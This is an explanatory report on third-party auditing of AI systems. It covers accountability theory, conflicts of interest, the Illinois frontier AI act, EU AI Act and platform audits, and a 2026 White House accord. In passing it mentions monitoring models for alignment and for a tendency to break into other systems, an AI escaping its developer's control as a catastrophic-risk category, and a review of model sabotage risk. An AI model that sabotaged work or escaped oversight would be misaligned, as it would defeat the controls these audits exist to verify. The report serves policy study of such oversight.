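# Third-party auditing of AI systems: public accountability, conflicts of interest and the growth of regulators' remits

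## What a third-party AI audit is and who answers to whom

A third-party audit of an AI system checks it against written requirements, called the audit criteria. The auditor belongs to neither the company that built the system nor that company's customers. It may examine a single product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, or a whole company, including its models, its security and how its managers decide that a model is fit to release. The organisation being audited is called the auditee. Food, aircraft, consumer goods and company accounts were subject to some form of outside check long before AI was.

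Governments have begun to rely on such audits for AI. In late September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), they agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Illinois has gone further and required an outside audit by law.

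### First, second and third parties

The terms "first-party", "second-party" and "third-party" come from product standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by two international standards bodies, defines a first-party check as one that a provider carries out on its own product, or an organisation on itself. A second-party check is carried out by someone with a user's interest in what is being checked, such as a bank that examines a chatbot before buying it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. The distinction depends on who controls the checker, which a contract alone doesn't determine. A consultant who runs an internal audit under the company's control is still doing first-party work, but an auditor whom the company pays and does not control can be a third party.

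Researchers who study AI audits often define "third party" more narrowly than the standards bodies do. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a survey of the field, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) used "second party" for contractors and kept "third party" for outsiders with no contractual tie to the company. Two academics, working as contractors for pymetrics, a firm that sells software for screening job candidates, examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. The firm marketed the result as a third-party audit. Members of the research community objected in an open letter that pymetrics had funded the study and that several of its employees were co-authors. Under the standards bodies' wording, the fee alone would not disqualify the audit, but the employees' co-authorship is much harder to reconcile with independence.

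The White House accord only makes sense if "third party" is used in the wider sense, as it is in most of the policy debate, because the companies hire their own auditors. ISO/IEC give regulators that protect consumers as an example of *second* parties, because they represent the people who use the product, while a third party represents nobody. This matters for public accountability because if a private auditor takes over a consumer regulator's job, the checker becomes formally more neutral, but the public loses the only checker whose job was to represent it.

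### Audits, evaluations, certificates and uninvited research

Auditing something, in the ISO/IEC sense, means gathering information about it and judging objectively how far it meets requirements set beforehand. There are few clear examples in AI so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the companies with the most capable models, counts one from 2025 among the first of its kind. In that audit, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Many audits in other fields are compliance audits, where the auditor checks whether the auditee did what a rule, or its own published policy, says. Judging whether the policy is good enough to keep the risk acceptable is a separate task, called an adequacy assessment, and a company can pass a compliance audit with a policy that would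 fail this assessment.

The accord's schedule seems at odds with the requirement that criteria come first. Stan lists a deadline of 31 December 2026 for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards for technical safety controls. The auditor may therefore be hired a month before there are standards to audit against, although the audit itself could start later. Those standards will be the companies' internal ones.

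An evaluation is narrower than an audit and tests what a model can do or tends to do. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the US Commerce Department) have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies found safety problems which the developers then fixed. This testing is useful, but it is not an audit, because someone still has to decide which score is acceptable and whether the company did what it promised to do on seeing the score.

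Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product meets requirements. The standard example is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation. Manufacturers voluntarily pay for its certificate because buyers avoid goods without one. ISO/IEC caution that such a statement conveys assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee. Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that the certifier is competent and impartial.

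Some outsiders examine a system without the company's invitation. Journalists at ProPublica, for example, analysed a scoring system, sold by Northpointe, that courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. They found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. *Who Audits the Auditors?* treats this as a model third-party audit. By the stricter definition it is better called research, because Northpointe and ProPublica had no agreed criteria, and a company can always reply that the outsiders measured the wrong thing. But anyone could read ProPublica's analysis. HireVue, another seller of hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, which worked from company documents and interviews with people inside and outside the firm. Critics said that HireVue misrepresented the results, and readers who wanted the report had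 to accept a non-disclosure agreement. ORCAA had more access than ProPublica but its report was less public, a trade-off that recurs in this field.

The profession was very small at the time of the 2022 survey. Of 152 respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit of an AI system, and 11 had done so as third parties in the narrow sense, without a contract. These numbers don't suggest a mature industry, though the sample may well not represent the field.

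### What it means to hold someone accountable

"Accountability" began as bookkeeping. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, follows other scholars in tracing it to William I of England, who in 1085 made landholders render a count of what they held. The word now mostly means the reverse, that citizens call the authorities to account. It is also used so loosely that it can mean little more than good behaviour. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wanted a definition precise enough to tell whether a given arrangement qualifies.

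Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can include fines, but also a ruined reputation or the discomfort of explaining oneself on television. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Many audit offices, for example, can expose waste but must leave it to parliament to act on it. Bovens insists that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely providing information.

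It follows that a company can be transparent without being accountable. It can publish a 200-page safety report and still answer to nobody if no particular forum has the job of reading the report and the standing to question the company about it. For accountability to be *public*, the forum has to be the public or someone who acts for it.

The White House accord meets this test only weakly. The actors are clear enough. The obligation is self-imposed, which Bovens allows (he gives voluntary audits as an example). Under the December timetable, the reviewing forum is an independent committee of each company's board, which the companies "will aim" to convene by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post. The government's AI task force can ask questions when it meets the companies. Because the pledge is voluntary, the consequence of breaking it is mainly embarrassment, and only if someone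 outside the company finds out.

### The chain with and without an auditor

In the ordinary arrangement power passes down a chain by delegation:

voters → legislature → regulator → company

Voters give authority to representatives, who pass a law and assign an agency to enforce it against companies. Account-giving, as Bovens describes it, goes in the opposite direction. The company explains itself to the regulator, the regulator to a minister or directly to the legislature, and the legislators to voters at the next election. Everyone between the company and the voters is both a forum, which hears the account of the party below, and an actor, which answers to the party above.

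Private auditing adds a link:

voters → legislature → regulator → auditor → company

Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, built a general account of regulation around the intermediary. They observe that an intermediary often stands between the rule-maker and the target, supplying expertise, monitoring the target or building trust, although people usually picture only the other two parties. In AI auditing, the difficult relationship is the one between auditor and company. If the company picks and pays the auditor, it gains some power over the party meant to check it, which is a conflict of interest. The same three scholars stress in *Enriching the RIT framework* that it matters how intermediaries are selected and by whom.

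Information can be lost at each step from the company to the auditor, the regulator and the legislature. The company controls what the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators of leading AI models had only the access of an ordinary user, and that they typically worked under confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely saw. The auditor may owe its full report to the client and only a summary, or nothing, to the regulator. A regulator that receives a certificate instead of the evidence can tell the legislature little more than that the certificate exists. This problem probably gets worse with time, because an agency that leaves inspections to others for ten years will have few people left who could do them or tell when they are going badly.

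Bovens discusses the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't work out whom to blame. He had large public organisations in mind, but the problem also applies to an audit chain. After an accident, the company can point to the clean audit, the auditor to the criteria it had to apply, the regulator to the auditor, and the legislature to the regulator, and all of them might be right. The converse is the "problem of many eyes", in which one actor answers to several forums, each with its own idea of good conduct. An AI auditor answers to its professional peers, perhaps a licensing agency, possibly a court, and the client, which decides whether to hire it again.

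### Why governments delegate, and the worry about ritual

The main reason to add third-party auditors is expertise. Judging a frontier model takes rare skills and long access to confidential material, and most governments struggle to hire and keep people who can do it. Brundage and colleagues also argue that private bodies can adjust to a new kind of model faster than a government agency can. Cost matters too, though it is less often the main argument. Where the audited company pays, as manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, industry covers the expense instead of taxpayers. There is also a constitutional argument that, because governments already regulate AI companies and want their products for national security, a separate auditing profession keeps oversight from being concentrated in one institution.

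The best-known case against auditing predates AI audits. *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, a 1990s book by Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, examined the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America, which had begun in the early 1980s and spread from finance to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power traced this growth to political demands for accountability. He argued, roughly, that because complex work is hard to inspect directly, auditors inspect the organisation's own systems for controlling it. The organisation learns to produce tidy systems and good records, which may have little to do with what its staff actually do, but the auditor's signature still reassures people. Careful and hollow audits produce much the same document, so outsiders can't tell them apart until something goes wrong, and the usual response is then to order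 more audits.

Power's thesis is an interpretation of how institutions behave and includes no measured failure rate. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) addressed criticisms of the thesis, including the question of what mechanism sustains these effects. He pointed to a later model based on the audit trail, the record of work that a checker can follow.

Defenders of AI auditing reasonably reply that Power's concern applies less to AI, because an auditor can test the product directly. An auditor can make thousands of attempts to get a model to misbehave, which would be impossible with a hospital. But the more ambitious proposals also cover the company that makes the model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine governance records, safety culture and how decisions get made, because a safe model in a careless company is still dangerous. For that work, auditors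 would again have to rely on the kind of evidence Power worried about.

Brundage and colleagues, who defend third-party auditing, warn of "compliance theater", cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, and blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on excessive self-certification. They argue that letting companies check themselves is worse, that governments can't do all the checking, and that private auditors will be worth having if public authorities set minimum standards for them and punish negligent ones. Several of them work for organisations that do this kind of testing, including METR, so they have an interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong.

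Critics accept the same condition but doubt that anyone will meet it. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation, found that their designs differ widely, and concluded that a turn toward audits alone is unlikely to make anyone accountable for what algorithms do. *Who Audits the Auditors?* warns that while standards are missing, a company's claim that its system has been audited is hard to verify and may do harm by giving a bad product a good name. The paper still recommends making independent audits compulsory, with clear standards and disclosure of key findings. The disagreement is mostly about whether the public institutions and rules around the auditor will exist and work, and much less about whether outside scrutiny is a good idea.

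### Mission creep

Mission creep occurs when a regulator's activity grows beyond the purpose for which it was given its powers, without a new decision by the legislature. When an agency applies its existing powers to a new technology within that purpose, this is adaptation rather than mission creep.

Delegation and mission creep damage the chain of accountability in different places. When a legislature delegates checking to private auditors, it has authorised the work, but the public may lose sight of how power is used because the details are in contracts and confidential reports. Under mission creep, a regulator may openly use power that no one agreed to give it. Both problems can also occur together. A regulator that approves the criteria for private audits could add a subject that the legislature never gave it authority over, and companies would comply to keep their certificates. The regulator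 would have extended its reach without issuing an order that a court could review.

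## Finding out which laws apply and which demand an outside audit

Whether an AI system needs an outside audit depends on several laws that might apply, each with a different trigger. Illinois's law depends on the size of the developer and of its training run. The EU's AI Act applies according to what the system is used for, and the EU's Digital Services Act according to how many people use the service. Older laws against discrimination or fraud apply to whoever causes the harm, whether or not they used software. Working out which laws apply therefore requires knowing who trained the underlying model and with how much computing, what the seller offers the system for, where and how widely people use it, and what the company has told the public about it.

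The laws that apply usually don't require an outside audit. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), says recent frameworks in California, New York and parts of the EU require developers to assess their own risks and disclose what they find. Illinois added a requirement for independent verification.

### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in early July 2026. In *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law firm Latham & Watkins found no equivalent of the act's audit requirement in California or New York.

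The act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning and other later training. Any private person or organisation that trains such a model is a frontier developer. Only *large* frontier developers, whose gross revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must be audited. Other frontier developers must publish a basic report when they release a model but need no auditor. The act does not apply to government bodies, because its definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental organisations.

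From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must also "annually retain" an auditor, starting on the same date or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the time limit for publishing starts only when the developer receives the report.

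Under the Illinois act, the auditor checks compliance only with Section 10, which covers the framework, the reports that accompany new models, regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use, and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are outside Section 10, so an auditor could sign a clean report on a company that had hidden a serious incident from the state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the act's obligations.

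This is a compliance audit, because the act specifies which topics the framework must cover but lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. The auditor still has some room for judgement, because it must write a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real power.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" also limits what the auditor looks at. It covers a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or something like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or user. Biased decisions and leaks of personal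 data don't count, however many people they affect.

The auditor can see more than the state can. A developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which administers the act, receive a redacted copy of the audit report, and any access they request also comes "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted reports they hold from public-records requests. The drafters apparently expected officials to have some, but the act contains no procedure for obtaining them. It also gives neither body a routine right to examine a model.

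Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company violates the act if it fails to have an audit or to follow its own framework. For the smallest company that the audit duty covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Members of the public cannot sue under the act, but they keep any rights they have under other laws.

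The enrolled text, which both chambers passed, has the same definitions and audit duty, word for word, as the Illinois General Assembly's earlier engrossed version. The final text still appears to contain a mistake. Its public-records exemption for employees' reports refers to Section 30, but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20.

Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules if the federal requirements for incident reporting and outside audits are at least equivalent. The act also stops Illinois cities from regulating frontier models. That clause mentions only frontier models, so a city could apparently still regulate hiring software, for example, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the clause as reserving AI regulation to the state.

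### The EU's audit of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly outside audits, some of which cover AI. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", meaning they average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company pays for the audit and must give the auditor access to its data and premises. The Commission supervises these companies, can inspect them itself, and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

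The auditor checks the company against a whole chapter of duties. Among other things, the company must assess the risks that its service, including its recommendation algorithms, creates for the public, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Because the auditor has to judge whether those measures work, this audit includes some assessment of adequacy, which the Illinois audit largely lacks.

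The link to AI became closer when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. Some AI systems are built into a very large platform, and a chatbot with a search function could qualify as a very large search engine in its own right. For these systems, a recital in the regulation (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles) makes the platform law's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry". The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. But under the same recital, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A company might therefore keep an auditor's finding about its platform's chatbot out of an AI Act case by objecting.

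### The EU AI Act: who may assess their own system

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, often does this assessment itself, with no outside party involved.

Two annexes determine which AI systems are high-risk. Annex III lists eight areas of use, among them biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and AI is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that those laws cover and that needs third-party assessment. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the act to providers who sell in the EU, wherever they are established.

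| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Obligations apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, including hiring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, where the provider fully applies recognised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, where such standards don't exist or the provider doesn't fully apply them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
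| AI in products under EU safety law (Annex I) | Whoever the product's own law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The recognised standards, called harmonised standards, are technical documents, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. When a notified body is involved, it reviews the provider's quality management and technical documentation, can examine the training and test data, and carries out periodic audits afterwards. This is the closest the AI Act comes to a third-party audit. For biometric systems that police or migration authorities will use, a public authority does this instead of a notified body.

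The AI covered by the product row does not always need assessment by a notified body, even though a product's need for third-party assessment is part of what makes the AI inside it high-risk. Some product laws, such as the one for toys, let a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards assess its own product. Under the 2026 amendments, the manufacturer keeps that choice when the product contains high-risk AI.

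Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 set the dates in the table. They postponed the Annex III obligations by 16 months from 2 August 2026, and the Annex I obligations by 12 months from 2 August 2027. The European Union said it delayed them because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their supervisory and conformity assessment arrangements. The law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), lists the delay and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among eight changes to prioritise.

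To ease the shortage of assessors, bodies that already certify products under the older safety laws may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the product obligations apply. It will help manufacturers who want an early assessment, but any body that wants to assess products once those obligations apply will need a designation under the AI Act. An unofficial guide to the amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, notes that each designation now carries codes that limit which types of system the body may assess.

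The amendments also move some assessment work back into government. The AI Office now has exclusive supervision over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from a firm in the same group. If one of those systems needs a third-party assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for it. This removes the private assessor from the chain of accountability described earlier, but it also means that the same institution both clears the product and polices it.

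After a system is sold, national authorities can demand the provider's documentation and data and, in limited circumstances, its source code. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the lower figure applies, and the amendments extend this to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" firms.

### Laws that require disclosure only

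California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and was the model for much of the Illinois act. Levi and colleagues find that both acts use the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state's emergency services office, compared with three in Illinois. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but a company can comply without hiring an auditor. The law creates no routine inspections, so the state relies mostly on what developers report.

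New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not involve an outside auditor. The state amended the act after passing it, and descriptions of it conflict. Levi and colleagues report a threshold of 100 deaths or injuries for catastrophic risk and a condition that training cost more than $100 million in computing. Davis Wright Tremaine treats the amended act as part of a template that Illinois closely followed. Levi and colleagues' higher figures probably come from the original version, and a company near either threshold should read the amended text. New York shares Illinois's 72-hour deadline for incidents and its ceilings of $1 million and $3 million. It also sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, which gives the state some in-house expertise.

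In the EU, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training data since August 2025. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. The act presumes such risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign, explains how to comply. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to bring in independent outside evaluators as well as test models themselves, with exceptions, such as when they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. This makes the code the most demanding of the disclosure regimes on outside scrutiny, though it calls for an evaluation of the model and not an audit of the company.

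The Commission can inspect far more here than the American states can. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. A private assessor may therefore be involved, but the regulator makes the choice. Fines reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments added further powers, with penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. *Digital Omnibus on AI* presents these as powers over model developers, but the regulation's recitals connect them to the AI *systems* under the AI Office's supervision, which is the safer reading.

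### Older laws that apply without mentioning AI

Most AI systems are too small for the frontier laws to cover, and many fall outside the EU's high-risk lists too. General law still applies to them, and in the United States it provides most of the rules they must follow.

| Area of law | What the regulator can inspect | Is a private assessor involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment discrimination (US) | An employer's records, usually after a complaint | Not by law; employers often hire psychologists to validate a test |
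| Consumer protection (US) | Documents and testimony, once an investigation opens | Often after a settlement, for years |
| Data protection (EU) | Personal data, equipment and premises; authorities can run their own audits | Optional certification |
| Medical devices | In the US, the maker's evidence before sale for riskier devices, and its factories | In the EU, a notified body for most medical software; in the US, mainly the regulator itself |
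| Bank models (US) | The bank's models, records and validation reports | Someone independent of the model's builders, who may be an employee |
| Securities disclosure (US) | Company records, by subpoena | An outside auditor checks the accounts but doesn't test claims about AI |

Discrimination law applies to hiring algorithms because it covers employment practices of any kind. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a selection method that disproportionately excludes a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate, unless the employer can justify it as necessary for the job. In 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, so private lawsuits now matter more. In one, Derek Mobley, who had applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software, sued Workday itself. A federal judge let the case proceed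 on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 allowed older applicants to join a collective claim of age discrimination. In such lawsuits, the plaintiffs' expert may be the first outsider to examine how a system works, but the lawsuits take years and begin only after someone has been harmed.

In consumer protection, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including false claims about what an AI product does. It has no general power to approve products in advance, but its settlements often require a company to hire an outside assessor, even when the law the company broke contains no audit requirement. Facebook's 2012 privacy settlement, for example, required independent assessments every two years for twenty years.

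European data protection law applies whenever a system processes personal data, as nearly all hiring and lending tools do. The organisation using a risky system must assess its effects on people's rights, but may do so itself. Unlike in Illinois, the regulator has the right to enter premises and audit the processing, and any private certificate is optional. It can also impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

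Bank supervision comes closest to what AI auditors would like to do. Since 2011, American supervisors have expected banks to have their models, including those bought from vendors, challenged by competent people who did not build them. The validator may work for the bank, making this what standards bodies call a first-party check, but government examiners with broad access then review the work. The results are mostly confidential, so the public learns little.

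Securities law governs what companies tell investors. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claims about their use of AI that they could not support. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning protects the company from a claim that it hid the danger, but it doesn't oblige anyone to check how well the company is managing that danger.

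### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026 belongs to none of these groups because it is not law. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the document. It sets out four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and any tendency to break into other systems.
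2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

The intentions in the third layer are the company's own, so this is also a compliance audit. One of the accord's stated aims is to give the public confidence, but nothing in the published account requires the company to share the auditor's findings with the public or the government.

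Besides hiring the auditor, each company has until 31 December 2026 to form the internal team and announce how and when it will put technical controls in place. The internal standards and the board committee's meeting are due by 31 January 2027. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but there is no penalty for missing a deadline and no official is responsible for enforcing the dates. According to Basu, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law.

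Other laws could penalize a company in some cases. A company that falsely told customers it had passed an outside audit would risk an FTC case for deception. California already bans materially false statements by frontier developers about how they manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois act, which takes effect in January 2027, includes the same ban. Both exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. Lying about the auditor's findings would be a clear case for a penalty. Missing the December deadline would be much harder to punish, since a broken promise is not a false statement if the company intended to keep it when it made it.

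The accord probably would not exempt a company from the Illinois audit either. Illinois accepts only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents as substitutes, and these must include equivalent incident reporting, which is not one of the accord's four layers.

### Placing a hiring tool

Suppose a Chicago firm with annual revenue of €10 million sells software that ranks job applicants. The software is built on a language model that the firm licenses from a larger company. The firm has customers in Chicago, New York City and Berlin.

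The firm's revenue is far below $500 million, so none of the duties that state frontier laws place on large developers apply. If it fine-tunes the licensed model, its status in Illinois is less clear. The Illinois act counts the original training run and later fine-tuning together, and it is unclear whether a firm that adds a little training to someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer. Even if it does, the firm would owe some reporting but no audit.

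In Berlin, the tool is high-risk under the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment among the fields whose obligations begin on 2 December 2027. The Act exempts tools that do only minor or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, and ranking applicants on their personal characteristics is profiling. The firm must therefore carry out a conformity assessment, which it may do without an outside auditor. A version on the market before the deadline has a grace period until its design changes significantly. Once the rules apply, the firm's maximum fine for breaking them is 3% of turnover, or about €300,000, instead of €15 million, because it is a small company. The employer's own duties include human oversight and telling applicants that it uses the tool. Data protection law already applies, with no grace period, and lets the German authorities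 inspect.

In Chicago, federal discrimination law applies to the employer and, if the theory in the Workday case holds, perhaps to the vendor. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has also barred employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell applicants that they use it. Neither law requires an outside audit. Of the three cities, only New York requires one. Its hiring law bars employers from using such a tool without a yearly independent bias audit. A careful vendor would probably use that audit to reassure customers in the other two cities, and those customers should ask what it covered.

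### Placing a frontier model

A hypothetical company with $10 billion in revenue is listed in New York and has signed the accord. It trained a model with 10^27 operations and sells it as a chatbot in the United States and Europe.

At the end of 2026, California requires the company to publish a framework and report incidents, and the EU requires it to do the testing and documentation that apply to systemic-risk models. The company must also disclose material risks to investors and avoid deceiving customers. Federal vetting is voluntary. Newsday reports that an executive order gives the government up to a month to examine the national-security risks of the most advanced models before release, if the developer agrees. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finalised the framework for this vetting in August but declined to publish it, so outsiders can't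 tell what the company would be agreeing to.

In January 2027, New York's reporting duties begin, and the company must file a disclosure statement with Illinois and pay a share of the cost of running the act. Operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement can cost $1,000 a day. The statement identifies the company, its larger owners and its contacts, but includes nothing about safety. Throughout 2027, the accord's auditor may be the only outsider checking the company's controls against catastrophic risk, and no law requires that check. Illinois will require the first compulsory audit in 2028, unless Congress intervenes first with legislation like the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight.

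The platform audit could come sooner. The Digital Services Act requires a yearly audit if the chatbot's search function has 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission designates it as a very large search engine. That auditor would look at harms to users and to public debate, which the Illinois definition leaves out.

Further laws apply depending on how the model is used, mostly to other companies. A manufacturer that builds it into diagnostic software needs medical-device approval and, in the EU, usually an assessment by a notified body. A bank that uses it to score borrowers has to validate it. If the Chicago firm licenses it to rank job applicants, the firm and its customers have to answer for any discrimination. The Illinois auditor has no duty to look for discrimination, even though it will have better access to the model than any of them.

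## Choosing the standard the auditor checks against

An auditor looks for what its criteria mention, so even a skilled auditor with full access to a model in Illinois could miss discrimination if the criteria omit it. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) devised a scale for grading an audit's independence, but they concede that a high grade on a badly designed audit "buys only well-attested irrelevance". *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people and do more to protect AI companies.

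### What a clean report means

Criteria can concern a process or an outcome. For hiring software, a process criterion could require the vendor to test for bias before each release and keep the results. An outcome criterion could be the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in US employment guidance, which treats a group's selection rate as suspicious if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Process criteria are easier to check and go out of date more slowly, but a company can follow every step and still sell a biased product. An auditor using outcome criteria would catch that, but only if the criteria set a threshold. New York City's hiring law requires auditors to calculate the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, found that few existing resources for evaluating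 AI cover both how an organisation builds and runs a system and what the system does.

An auditor can check a company against the company's own framework or against an outside rule. A company's framework fits its products and can change as fast as they do, which a statute can't, but it lets the company decide what counts as passing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, describes three uses for outside assessors: confirming a developer's claims, testing them with independent methods, and adding expertise. All three start from the developer's own risk assessment. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that once evaluation on the companies' terms becomes normal, its purpose narrows to what developers need.

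An outside rule can be weak too, so the choice between a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment is a separate one.

The last choice is how sure the auditor has to be. Accountants distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that it found nothing to suggest the company's claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, it gathers enough evidence to state with high but not absolute confidence that the claim is right. The EU's detailed rules for platform audits require reasonable assurance.

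### Passing one check and failing the other

Suppose a developer called Larkfield publishes a framework with a rule about biological weapons. Before releasing a model, staff will give it 200 written questions on handling dangerous viruses, and if it answers more than 80% correctly, the company will add safeguards. Larkfield's new model gets 148 right, or 74%, and the company releases it without adding safeguards.

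A compliance auditor obtains the test records, confirms that staff tested the version they later released, counts the answers again and finds that the release committee approved the model after seeing the score. The auditor correctly reports that Larkfield did what it promised.

An adequacy assessor then judges whether the promise itself was adequate. Practising virologists average 65% on the same questions, so Larkfield's rule would let through a model that outscores most specialists. Staff also did little to draw out the model's full ability. They asked each question once and counted refusals as wrong answers. When the assessor repeats the test on a version that doesn't refuse and has a search tool, it scores 88%. The assessor concludes that the framework does not keep the risk acceptable.

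Both reports are accurate. If the Illinois act applied to Larkfield, it would require only the first report, and the company could advertise that it had passed an independent audit.

Larkfield can fairly reply that answering questions about viruses is very different from growing one, so the virologists' average may be the wrong standard. The adequacy assessor also needs criteria, and experts can disagree about them. A compliance auditor never has to settle that disagreement, which is surely part of the appeal of compliance audits.

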